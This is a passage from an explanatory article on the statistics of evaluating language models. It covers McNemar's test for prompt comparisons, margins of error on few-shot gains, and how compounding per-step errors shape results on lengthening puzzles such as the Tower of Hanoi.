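The released model gained three questions and the other late checkpoint gained at most four, so neither met the threshold. For the preview model's step-by-step answers, changing only the grader shifted the score by five questions, almost as much as the gain the team was looking for.

### Why six changes are the minimum

Since the model answers the same questions under both prompts, the right test compares the two results for each question. The standard method is McNemar's test, which *Equity in the Use of ChatGPT for the Classroom* (2024) explains with exam questions put to two chatbots. Applied to prompts, the test counts only the questions that the model gets right under one prompt and wrong under the other, because the rest don't show which prompt is better.

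For demonstrations, let g be the number of questions that go from wrong to right (gains) and l the number that go from right to wrong (losses). If demonstrations make no difference overall, each changed answer is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a coin toss. With n = g + l changed answers and more gains than losses, the exact two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,l)] / 2ⁿ

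where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Five gains and no losses give 2/32 = 0.063, while six gains and no losses give 2/64 = 0.031. No result with fewer than six changed answers can therefore reach p < 0.05.

The test has a quicker approximate version, but *Comparison of ontology alignment systems across single matching task* (2017) notes that it needs at least 25 changed answers. The exact version is somewhat strict. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) uses a milder version, the mid-p test, which subtracts half the probability of the observed result from the one-sided p-value before doubling it. Under the mid-p test, five gains and no losses would be enough for significance at the 5% level, but the test doesn't guarantee a false-positive rate below 5%.

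A net gain of six is only sufficient if nothing gets worse. The table shows how quickly the requirement rises under the exact test.

| Losses | Gains needed for p < 0.05 | Net gain | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 0.035 |
| 5 | 15 | 10 | 0.041 |
| 7 | 18 | 11 | 0.043 |

By one grader's count, Agaram's preview model answered six more questions correctly with the step-by-step instruction, but the p-value was 0.21, which corresponds to eleven questions gained and five lost. For the released model with worked demonstrations, the reported p-value of 0.63 corresponds to ten gained and seven lost, so 17 of the 40 answers changed even though the total rose by only three.

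A test of this size also misses large improvements. Suppose demonstrations correct the answers to a fifth of all questions and spoil the answers to one in twenty, a true gain of 15 points. On 40 questions, the expected result is eight gains and two losses, which gives p = 0.11.

### Arithmetic improved and the rest did not

Kumaresan and colleagues also broke down the released model's results by question type, which their rule did not cover. With three worked demonstrations, correct arithmetic answers rose from 3 to 11 out of 12. Since the total rose only from 14 to 17, correct answers on the other 28 questions must have fallen from 11 to 6.

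The arithmetic result means either eight gains and no losses (p = 0.008) or nine gains and one loss (p = 0.02). Either would be convincing as the only comparison, but four question types, two late checkpoints and two alternative prompts gave sixteen comparisons in which a striking result could have appeared by chance. A simple correction is to multiply the p-value by the number of comparisons. The 0.008 then becomes 0.03 if we count only the four question types, or 0.13 if we count all sixteen comparisons.

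However, arithmetic is not an arbitrary subgroup, because someone who knew the earlier research could have predicted that it would gain most. Wei and colleagues and Kojima and colleagues had found that worked demonstrations greatly improved performance on arithmetic word problems. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of chain-of-thought and direct-answer prompts from 110 papers. Writing out the steps added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic, but less than one point on everything else.

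Among the ten gains and seven losses, nearly all the arithmetic changes were gains and most of the others were losses. If the effect of the demonstrations did not depend on the type of question, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 200 times, by Fisher's exact test. The demonstrations therefore probably affected arithmetic differently from the other questions, even though the test of the total detected no overall effect.

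It is less clear that the demonstrations lowered accuracy on the other questions. The drop from 11 correct answers to 6 could be chance, since p would be 0.06 even if five answers changed from right to wrong and none changed from wrong to right. If some of these questions had few possible answers, several of the original 11 may have been lucky guesses. The demonstrations may also have suited arithmetic better than logic or ordering. A new test with more questions of each type, and demonstrations matched to the type, could distinguish between these explanations.

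The model's low arithmetic score with direct answers reflected the prompt, not a limit on its reasoning. For the other question types, the evidence shows only that the model failed with the three prompts tried, on 28 questions. Kumaresan and colleagues note that other ways of prompting might work.

### What a hard level of 100 questions can detect

The same reasoning applies to benchmarks that sort questions by difficulty. Let N be the number of questions at a level, c the share of answers that change when demonstrations are added, and D the shot gain as a fraction. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the true gain is

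D ± 1.96 × √((c − D²) / N)

If a hard level has 100 questions, and five answers change from wrong to right while five change from right to wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy is 0 ± 6.2 points. A finding of "no gain on hard questions" would then be compatible with a true gain of six points, which is large for a model that starts at 10% accuracy.

The width depends on both the number of questions and how many answers change. The table gives the margin in points when the measured gain is zero.

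| Questions | 10% of answers change | 20% change | 40% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±9.8 | ±13.9 | ±19.6 |
| 100 | ±6.2 | ±8.8 | ±12.4 |
| 250 | ±3.9 | ±5.5 | ±7.8 |
| 1,000 | ±2.0 | ±2.8 | ±3.9 |

By this formula, Agaram's gain from worked demonstrations was 7.5 points, plus or minus 20, so the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 27.

If a difficulty level has 100 questions and 10% of the answers change, the true gain has to be about 9 points for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Nearly every change would have to be an improvement. Detecting a 3-point gain under the same conditions would take about 870 questions. Few benchmarks have that many at their hardest level, because hard questions are expensive to write and check.

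A common mistake is to test each difficulty level separately and then compare which results are significant. Suppose an easy and a hard level have 100 questions each, and adding demonstrations changes whether ten answers are correct at each level. On the easy level, nine answers become correct and one becomes wrong, which raises accuracy by 8 points (p = 0.02). On the hard level, six become correct and four become wrong, which raises accuracy by 2 points (p = 0.75). An evaluator making this mistake would report that demonstrations help on easy questions but not on hard ones.

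That claim is about the difference between the two gains, which is 6 points. Combining the margins of error for the two levels gives this difference a margin of √(6.0² + 6.2²) = 8.6 points. The true difference could be anywhere from −3 to 15 points, so the data do not show that demonstrations help less on hard questions. Agaram's case was the opposite, with an unremarkable total but a clear difference between groups.

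### One set of demonstrations is one sample

The formula above covers only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The gain might also be different with another three demonstrations, or with the same three in a different order, and adding questions does not reduce this uncertainty.

Let τ be the standard deviation of the true gain across possible sets of demonstrations, and s the standard error from the questions. If an evaluator averages over K randomly chosen sets, the standard error of the average gain is roughly

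√(τ²/K + s²)

For example, suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 10% of the answers change (so s is 1 point), and τ is 4 points. With one set of demonstrations, the 95% margin is about ±8 points, rather than the ±2 you would expect from the number of questions. With five sets, it is about ±4.

Four points is an assumption, and the variation can be larger, as Qwen3-8B's swings on LogiNumSynth showed. An evaluator who tests only one set of examples cannot estimate τ. If the score doesn't improve, the evaluator can conclude only that those particular examples did not help. Concluding that demonstrations in general don't help requires testing several sets, with different examples and orders.

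### A financial benchmark and its strict scorer

IndiaFinBench contains 406 questions about documents from India's central bank and securities regulator. Each involves finding a rule or deadline, doing a calculation, judging whether two passages contradict each other, or working out the order or timing of events. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) tested twelve models without demonstrations, then gave four of the better ones three demonstrations for each type of task.

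All four improved on numerical questions, by 2.1 to 16.3 points. The table gives the changes as numbers of questions, calculated from the reported percentages.

| Model | Rules (174) | Numerical (92) | Contradiction (62) | Timing (78) | All (406) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2 | +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Qwen3-32B | +3 | +2 | 0 | 0 | +5 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | +2 | +2 | +2 | +6 | +12 |
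| Llama 4 Scout 17B | +7 | +15 | −8 | −6 | +8 |

Three of the four gains on numerical questions are only two questions each, which could easily be chance. Only Llama 4 Scout's gain of 15 is clearly real, because it would be statistically significant whichever individual answers changed. Numerical questions were the hardest type for the twelve models on average, so in this case demonstrations helped most on hard material.

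However, much of that gain may come from formatting. Pall's strict scorer accepts a reply if it matches the reference exactly, if its words overlap enough, or if it contains the same set of numbers. A correct reply that also shows its working can therefore fail because of the extra numbers. The zero-shot prompt for numerical questions made this more likely because it included an instruction to show the calculation steps, while the general prompt called for the answer alone. Three examples would show the model which form the answer should take.

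Pall used phi4-mini, a small Microsoft model, to check how many correct answers the strict scorer had rejected. It graded the zero-shot replies to all questions except those about contradictions. Llama 4 Scout had 67 strict errors on these questions, and phi4-mini accepted 58 of them as correct, leaving nine. Demonstrations raised the number of Scout's numerical answers that passed the strict scorer by 15, so at least six of the newly passing answers replaced ones phi4-mini had already accepted. The true number is probably higher, because the nine errors were spread over three types of question and demonstrations are unlikely to have fixed them all.

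Similarly, LLaMA-3.3-70B gained ten questions on these three types, but phi4-mini had left only five of LLaMA's zero-shot answers marked wrong, so at least half of the gain probably came from format.

These estimates depend on a judge that makes mistakes. Pall reviewed 174 replies on which phi4-mini and a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, disagreed, and sided with phi4-mini on only 43% of them. A separate check of the Gemini judge found three errors, and in each it had accepted a numerical reply with sound working but a wrong result. If phi4-mini is lenient in the same way, more than nine of Llama 4 Scout's original answers were wrong. Judging the 3-shot replies the same way as the zero-shot ones would give a better estimate of the gain in correct answers.

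Llama 4 Scout's drop on contradictions, from 61 to 53 correct out of 62, is also unlikely to be due to chance (p ≤ 0.02). The right answer is "no" for 53 of these questions, so the model would get the same score by always answering "no". This may be a coincidence, but if most of the demonstrations had "no" as their answer, the model may have copied it. Counting its "yes" answers would show whether it always answered "no". Pall suggests more generally that examples can interfere with answers that were already clear.

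Other details of the set-up moved scores by about as much as the demonstrations, which produced overall gains of 0.4 to 3.0 points. When Pall reran the zero-shot test with a uniform limit of 512 tokens, in some cases through a different provider, scores fell by 3.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 for Llama 4 Scout and 1.5 for Qwen3-32B, and rose by 1.0 for LLaMA-3.3-70B.

The questions are not fully independent either, since all 406 come from 34 documents. Allowing for this reduced the number of model pairs with a significant difference in accuracy from 36 to 29 out of 66. It would probably also widen the margins of error on the gains from few-shot examples.

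### When the hard questions are not harder

IndiaFinBench labels its questions easy, medium or hard according to the number of reasoning steps. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of the twelve models. LLaMA-3.3-70B's accuracy rose with difficulty, from 79.4% on easy questions to 85.2% on medium and 90.6% on hard. Pall explains that hard questions often state the chain of amendments to follow, while a medium question may depend on one subtle qualifying phrase.

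Pall does not report the 3-shot results by difficulty, but such a breakdown could easily mislead. LLaMA-3.3-70B could gain at most 9.4 points on the hard questions and 20.6 on the easy ones, so a smaller gain on "hard" questions might only mean that the model already answered most of them correctly. With 64 hard questions, the margin of error on the gain would also be about ±8 points if 10% of the answers changed.

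Before comparing gains across levels, an evaluator should therefore check that the tested model's zero-shot accuracy falls as the labels predict. Reporting how many questions leave room for improvement would also help. All twelve models answered 143 of the 406 questions correctly without demonstrations, so demonstrations could lower a model's score on those questions but not raise it.

### A large gain with a second change

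In the next experiment, the gain from demonstrations is far too large to be chance, but its cause is uncertain. LLaDA-8B is a masked diffusion language model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over a series of steps instead of writing from left to right. *LogicDiff* (Aman, 2026) reports that LLaDA-8B scored 22.0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, with no demonstrations and 70.0% with eight worked ones.

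The model could use up to 256 tokens for its answer in the zero-shot run and 512 in the 8-shot run, and Aman lists the shorter limit among the study's limitations. Some of the 48-point gain may come from the longer limit. Both runs used 256 filling steps, so the model had to fill two blanks per step in the 8-shot run instead of one, which may have lowered its 8-shot score.

Another result suggests that the token limit was not the main problem. Aman trained a small add-on to recognize the logical role of each blank and used it to change the order in which the model filled the blanks. Accuracy rose to 60.7% with no demonstrations, the same 256-token limit and no change to the model's own weights, so 256 tokens were enough for most of the problems. With eight demonstrations, the new order did not improve accuracy, so Aman suggests that demonstrations solve the same ordering problem by giving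 the model a template. Measuring the effect of demonstrations alone would still require a zero-shot run with 512 tokens.

On the harder problems of MATH-500, accuracy was 23.6% with no demonstrations and about 27% with eight, a small gain that could be chance with 500 problems. Results like this prompt claims about reasoning limits. But Aman also cites JustGRPO, a reinforcement-learning method for models of this kind, which scores 45.1% on MATH and 89.1% on GSM8K. Further training can evidently raise such a model's accuracy above its score with eight demonstrations.

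### Many tasks with few questions each

PhysFieldBench tests whether models can interpret images of physical fields, for example by judging from the airflow around two cars which has more drag. It has 24 tasks, but only 40 to 60 questions for each. Ma, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *PhysFieldBench*, rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100:

score = 100 × (a − r) / (1 − r)

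Here a is the accuracy and r is the accuracy expected from guessing. On a two-choice task with 50 questions, one extra correct answer raises the score by 4 points. If a new prompt changes 20% of the answers, the 95% margin of error on its effect is about ±25 points.

The main results are zero-shot, and Ma and colleagues examine few-shot prompting separately. With tasks this small, an evaluator should expect a mixture of gains and losses. If two demonstrations truly raised accuracy by 3 points on each of eighteen tasks, about six tasks would still appear to get worse by chance. Explaining each change separately would therefore mean explaining noise. The average over the eighteen tasks is more informative, with a margin of roughly ±5 points on the rescaled score.

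Fine-tuning changed scores by far more than these margins. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model that takes both images and text, on 250 examples from each of eighteen tasks. Its score on new questions from those tasks rose from −8.1 to 58.2, but it reached only 16.2 on six tasks left out of the training. The model could learn the trained tasks despite its low initial score, but the weak transfer suggests that it learned much of this from the training examples, rather than already having a general ability that the right prompt could have brought out.

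### When careful scoring leaves little for demonstrations to add

Besides surveying earlier papers, Sprague and colleagues tested 14 models on 20 datasets. They found that chain-of-thought prompts performed about as well with demonstrations as without, and that adding demonstrations had little effect on which tasks benefited from writing out steps. They had also tailored their answer-extraction program to each model and dataset, so it could read most answers. Two of the main uses of demonstrations are to get a model to write out steps and to show it the answer format, but here the prompt already asked for steps and the program handled most format problems.

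That conclusion rests on an average over 20 datasets, and an individual dataset may differ. MuSR, which includes long murder mysteries, is a plausible candidate. The rule is that the murderer is the suspect with a motive, the means and an opportunity, but the model has to work out from the story who had each. Sprague and colleagues call such tasks semi-symbolic because they combine a formal rule with common-sense judgments. A worked demonstration could supply the rule and show how to check each suspect, while a request to think step by step does neither. If demonstrations raised scores on MuSR but not on the other datasets, the average would barely change, even though a model's failure on MuSR without them could come from lacking the procedure.

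## Puzzles that keep one rule and grow longer

Hard questions often differ from easy ones in more than length, but an evaluator can make a puzzle with one fixed rule harder just by adding steps. Accuracy on such puzzles falls steeply as they grow, even when a model does every step equally well. Solving a puzzle at five steps and failing at fifty can therefore look like a reasoning limit, and the steep fall can hide the benefit of a better prompt.

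### Three tasks of five to fifty steps

In *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested five models on three tasks, at lengths from 5 to 50 steps in increments of 5. In the grid task, the model rotates and shifts the numbers in a 3 × 3 grid. In the variable task, it updates seven variables that must always hold different digits. In the alliance task, ten agents gain allies and rivals one tie at a time. Each new tie can imply others, and the final question is about one pair of agents.

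Five models, none of them a reasoning model, each attempted 40 problems at each length of each task, for 6,000 attempts in all. The prompts contained no demonstrations.

To describe the results, let p₁ be the probability of doing the first step correctly, p₂ the probability of doing the second correctly if the first was correct, and so on. If one mistake ruins the answer, the accuracy on a problem with N steps is

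accuracy = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N

If all these probabilities equal the same number p, the per-step accuracy, this becomes

accuracy = pᴺ

Chapra and colleagues fitted one p for each model and task. The table also gives, in brackets, the number of steps at which the fitted accuracy drops to 50%.

| Model | Grid | Variables | Alliances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.929 (9) | 0.987 (53) | 0.863 (5) |
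| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.930 (10) | 0.950 (14) | 0.736 (2) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.924 (9) | 0.955 (15) | 0.684 (2) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.634 (2) | 0.767 (3) | too low to estimate |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.688 (2) | 0.634 (2) | too low to estimate |

Small differences in p have large effects on longer puzzles. On the variable task, Claude's 0.987 and Gemini's 0.950 are less than four percentage points apart, but Claude's fitted curve reaches 50% at about four times the length that Gemini's does.

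### How well the formula fits

The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent. Chapra and colleagues expect it to overestimate the score, because a wrong intermediate result misleads the model on all later steps. That reason is doubtful, since an attempt with one error has already failed, so further errors can't lower the score. The formula would overestimate the score on long problems if the model became less reliable as its text grew longer, even without an earlier mistake.

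Differences between problems have the opposite effect. Suppose p is 0.98 on half of the problems and 0.88 on the other half. At 50 steps, overall accuracy is 18%, almost all of it from the easier half. A p of 0.93 on every problem would give under 3%.

Claude's results show deviations in both directions.

| Steps | Grid, measured (%) | Grid, fitted (%) | Variables, measured (%) | Variables, fitted (%) |
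|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.5 | 69 | 97.5 | 94 |
| 10 | 25.0 | 48 | 90.0 | 88 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 23 | 67.5 | 77 |
| 50 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 55.0 | 52 |

The formula describes the variable task well. On the grid task, it overestimates success on short problems and underestimates it on the longest ones. Some of the unexpected successes may be luck, since 21% of Claude's correct grid answers followed at least one wrong step.

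The curve fits DeepSeek less well. DeepSeek solved 37.5% of the 5-step variable problems and 52.5% of the 20-step ones, where the fitted curve gives 79% and 40%. The formula is therefore a rough guide, but it is good enough to show what happens to a gain from few-shot demonstrations.

### A halved error rate that looks like no gain

If demonstrations raise a model's per-step accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95, they halve its error rate per step, whatever the length of the problem. The effect on the final score still depends heavily on length.

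| Steps | Accuracy without demonstrations (%) | Accuracy with demonstrations (%) | Shot gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.0 | 77.4 | 18.3 |
| 10 | 34.9 | 59.9 | 25.0 |
| 20 | 12.2 | 35.8 | 23.7 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The gain from few-shot demonstrations peaks at about 13 steps and then shrinks towards zero. Gains on ProverQA followed a similar pattern and were largest where zero-shot accuracy was in the middle range.

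Demonstrations helped this model equally at every step, but an evaluator who tested it only at 10 and 100 steps would find that they helped a lot on the easy 10-step problems and not at all on the hard 100-step ones. Those results could easily mislead the evaluator into concluding that no prompt would let the model reason for 100 steps, and that the examples taught it something that works only on short problems.

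A small test makes the problem worse. With 40 questions of 50 steps each, the evaluator should expect about three correct answers with demonstrations and none without. McNemar's exact test needs at least six changed answers to reach significance, so it would usually miss the improvement.

One remedy is to report per-step accuracy, fitted over several lengths. Another is to report the length that the model solves half the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the length H at which accuracy drops to a chosen level s:

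H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s = 0.5, the demonstrations in the example raise H from 6.6 steps to 13.5, so the model can handle problems about twice as long. This describes the improvement much better than "no gain at 100 steps" does.

Neither measure works if every answer is wrong. A score of 0 out of 40 at 50 steps shows, with 95% confidence, that accuracy is below 7.2%, so p is below about 0.95. Models with p = 0.90 and p = 0.94 could both plausibly produce that score. The evaluator then has to test shorter problems or record where the first error occurs. If p is constant, the first error comes at step 1/(1 − p) on average, which is step 10 for p = 0.90 and step 20 for p = 0.95. Forty attempts at a long puzzle would usually be enough to tell these two values apart, even if every final answer was wrong.

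Chapra and colleagues found that the first error in Claude's failed attempts came on average at step 8.5 on the grid task, 17.7 on the variable task and 4.3 on the alliance task.

### Five prompts for the alliance task

The alliance task was by far the hardest, with 1,953 failures in 2,000 attempts. To test whether the prompt caused the failures, Chapra and colleagues gave Claude five versions of it, each with 20 problems of 15 steps.

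| Prompt | Correct out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0 |
| Restate every relationship after each step | 0 |
| Strict output format | 0 |
| Update rule spelled out | 0 |
| Numbered slot for each agent | 4 |

They conclude that prompts can raise the limit somewhat but don't remove it, since 20% is far too low for practical use. They suggest that one wrong relationship causes errors in many others, and that a transformer's attention mechanism has no good way to keep the agents' relationships separate. They offer this as an explanation, not a proof that the task is impossible.

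The experiment is weak evidence for a limit. Claude had already scored 0 out of 40 at 15 steps in the main test, so the comparison began with a floor effect. A better prompt would have been more likely to show an improvement at 5 steps, where Claude scored 35%. The instruction to restate every relationship also lengthened the outputs by only 6%, about five tokens per step. That is too few to write out the relationships of ten agents, so Claude probably did little extra work.

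Four correct answers may also reflect a larger improvement than they seem to. By the formula, 20% at 15 steps corresponds to a per-step accuracy of about 0.90, while 0 out of 40 suggests less than 0.84. If the difference is real, numbered slots removed more than a third of the errors per step. But the difference could be chance, since four gains and no losses give p = 0.125. Some of the four may also have been lucky, since more than half of Claude's correct alliance answers in the main test followed wrong steps.

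Chapra and colleagues say that their study's main limitation is the lack of reasoning models, and that they would have to revise their explanation substantially if such models succeeded. Demonstrations are another obvious omission. The printed prompt for the variable task names an operation, SHIFT_RIGHT, without defining it. One worked demonstration would have made its meaning clear.

### More reasoning on a list of a thousand people

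Reasoning effort made a large difference in an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the model shuffled statements about people standing in a line, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asked whether one of the two people at the ends was in front of the other. Each problem had an original version and a version with some statements reworded in the form "Bob is behind Amy".

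The table gives accuracy in percent, with 200 problems at each length. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reasoning effort | 4 to 1,024 people, original | 4 to 1,024 people, reworded | 2,048 people, original | 2,048 people, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 64.5 | 53.0 |
| Medium | 99.4 | 98.8 | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 94.0 | 65.0 |

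With medium or high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 was almost perfect on puzzles with up to 1,024 people. Testing it only without reasoning would have greatly underestimated its limit.

The failures at 2,048 people don't show where its limit lies. In the shorter problems, the reworded statements all came from one end of the line, but at 2,048 they were scattered along it, so the drop to 65% on the reworded version could come from the length, the scattered wording or both. The original version fell less, to 94.0% with high effort.

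The number of people is also a poor measure of reasoning steps. A person at either end of the line appears in just one statement. If that statement puts her in front of her neighbor, she must be at the front of the line, which answers the question. A model that uses this shortcut can find one sentence among a thousand instead of linking a thousand inferences. Jiang and Zhai point out this shortcut themselves.

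They also tested eight models on chains of if-then rules, which are harder to solve with a shortcut. With 32 rules, all eight were within four points of chance on the original wording. But these models answered with little or no reasoning, so we can't tell from this result what GPT-5.4 could do at high effort.

Another result from the same paper shows how a limited thinking budget can look like a reasoning limit. With a thinking budget of 24,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B answered 87.0% of the original line problems correctly and 79.1% of the reworded ones. Among the answers it finished, accuracy was 100.0% and 99.6%, respectively. In nearly all of its failures, it ran out of tokens.

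### Carrying out a plan that the prompt supplies

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a few demonstrations and a list of common words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. The model then receives one word at a time and has to keep a running total. Each step is a lookup and an addition, and almost all the models they tested did the first step nearly perfectly.

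The models still failed on long sequences. Without written reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models fell below 50% within 15 turns. They had been given correct demonstrations and a complete plan, so they didn't fail for lack of the format or the procedure.

Per-step accuracy also fell over time. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The models made more mistakes when the history contained more errors. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they also got worse when the history contained errors.

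The models' own wrong answers seem to act as bad demonstrations. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

The finding affects how an evaluator should estimate p. If a score requires every step to be right, mistakes after the first don't change it. But an average over all steps, including those after a mistake, will understate how reliable the model is before its first mistake.

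Sinha and colleagues then gave the models many words at once and measured the longest list each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, no model managed more than six words. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 words, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps.

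A sum is easier than many long problems because a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups. In *LongCoT*, a benchmark of 2,500 problems in mathematics, chemistry, chess and other fields, the steps depend on one another, so a model can't reorder or group them as freely.

### The Tower of Hanoi and the claim of collapse

The best-known dispute over growing puzzles began in June 2025 with a study from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). It tested reasoning models on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

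The prompt stated the rules and gave one demonstration, a seven-move solution to the three-disk puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues did not vary the demonstration, so they did not measure how much demonstrations help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could use up to 64,000 tokens, and each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was nearly perfect with five disks. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight, and with more disks their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues call the drop in accuracy a complete collapse and suggest that it reflects a fundamental limit on how reasoning models scale.

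The formula predicts much of the collapse. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2% of its attempts, which corresponds to a per-move accuracy of 0.9933. If per-move accuracy stayed constant, the share of attempts solved would change with the number of disks as follows.

| Disks | Moves | Predicted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81 |
| 6 | 63 | 66 |
| 7 | 127 | 43 |
| 8 | 255 | 18 |
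| 9 | 511 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1 |

Each added disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so a constant error rate of less than 1% per move makes accuracy drop sharply when plotted against the number of disks. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy did fall to about zero at nine disks.

A constant error rate doesn't explain everything, however, because something besides the number of moves gets worse as the puzzle grows. Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. The shorter chains of thought also suggest that the models approached large puzzles differently.

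### Output length and impossible puzzles

Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) raised three main objections. The first is that the larger puzzles were impossible to answer in full, because at about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens has room for 12 or 13 disks at most. The models failed well below that size, but Lawsen argues that they may have stopped early when they could have continued. In one replication, a model stopped partway and wrote that it was keeping the answer short.

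Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version and removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from it. They pointed out that the first wrong move usually came long before the end, around move 100 of 1,023 with ten disks. Stopping early would leave a model's list of moves incomplete, but it wouldn't explain an illegal move near the beginning. They also reran DeepSeek-R1 with no randomness in its choice of tokens, and it failed slightly earlier than before.

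Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether output length explains the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently from about eight disks, with ten attempts at each size. This makes output length an unlikely cause, but it doesn't show that the model failed to understand the puzzle. Eight disks still require 255 correct moves, and errors accumulate over many short answers as they do over one long answer.

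Lawsen's second objection was that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is present. With a boat for three, the crossing is impossible for six or more pairs, yet the original study counted every such attempt as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases. They note that the models mostly failed from three pairs onward, although three pairs can cross in 11 moves.

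When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions of the puzzle, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved those with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, although those solutions are much shorter. With five pairs there are very few valid routes, while a larger boat allows a simple repeated pattern. The number of pairs is therefore a misleading measure of this puzzle's difficulty, and plotting accuracy against it could lead to very different conclusions.

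For the third objection, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Nearly all the programs were correct, though Lawsen acknowledges running too few trials for firm statistics. The models could therefore state the general method, but they may have recalled the program from training data, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. Writing a program also doesn't show that a model can carry out the method itself, which is what Shojaee and colleagues wanted to measure.

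### When the prompt contains the algorithm

Shojaee and colleagues also added the algorithm to the prompt. For the Tower of Hanoi, they gave a recursive procedure that moves all but the largest disk to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, then moves the others on top of it. The models failed at about the same puzzle size as before. The result was similar for Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers have to swap sides.

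An algorithm supplies the procedure that a list of moves leaves out. For Checker Jumping, however, the procedure was to try every possible move and backtrack after a dead end. The model still had to search for the solution, so the prompt saved it little work. The Tower of Hanoi procedure determines every move, but the model has to keep track of many nested calls to follow it.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, used a simpler rule. They asked for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle and told the model how to use each move's number in binary to find which disk to move. For example, move 12 is 1100 in binary. The last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. They also gave the disks random labels so a memorized solution would not work.

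Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 all became less accurate as c grew, with thinking switched on. Since the rule left nothing to plan, Raju and Netrapalli attribute the decline to an accumulation of small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model selects the relevant parts of its text. They found that a formula like pᴺ fits their data poorly and propose one with two adjustable numbers, r for the amount of noise and q for the number of ways in which an error can go. When q is 2, it reduces to

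accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

On this curve, accuracy stays near 100% for short tasks and then declines, but in the long run it declines more slowly than pᴺ. A better prompt that halves r nearly doubles accuracy on very long tasks. The gain in percentage points still shrinks as accuracy approaches zero, so the floor effect remains.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula on eight tasks, using about 200,000 prompts in all, and it fit most of them. A good fit doesn't prove that attention noise is the cause, because other kinds of error could produce a similar curve. The formula failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but it fit once the prompt prescribed a method. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that the model had been switching between methods for numbers of different lengths.

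Newer tests still show sharp declines. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, and attributes the collapse there to errors that compound until the solution is longer than the model can track. In *LEAD* (2026), the prompt gives the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, and the model writes each move and the resulting position. An evaluator can then tell whether a failure began with a wrong move or with a right move whose resulting position was recorded incorrectly.

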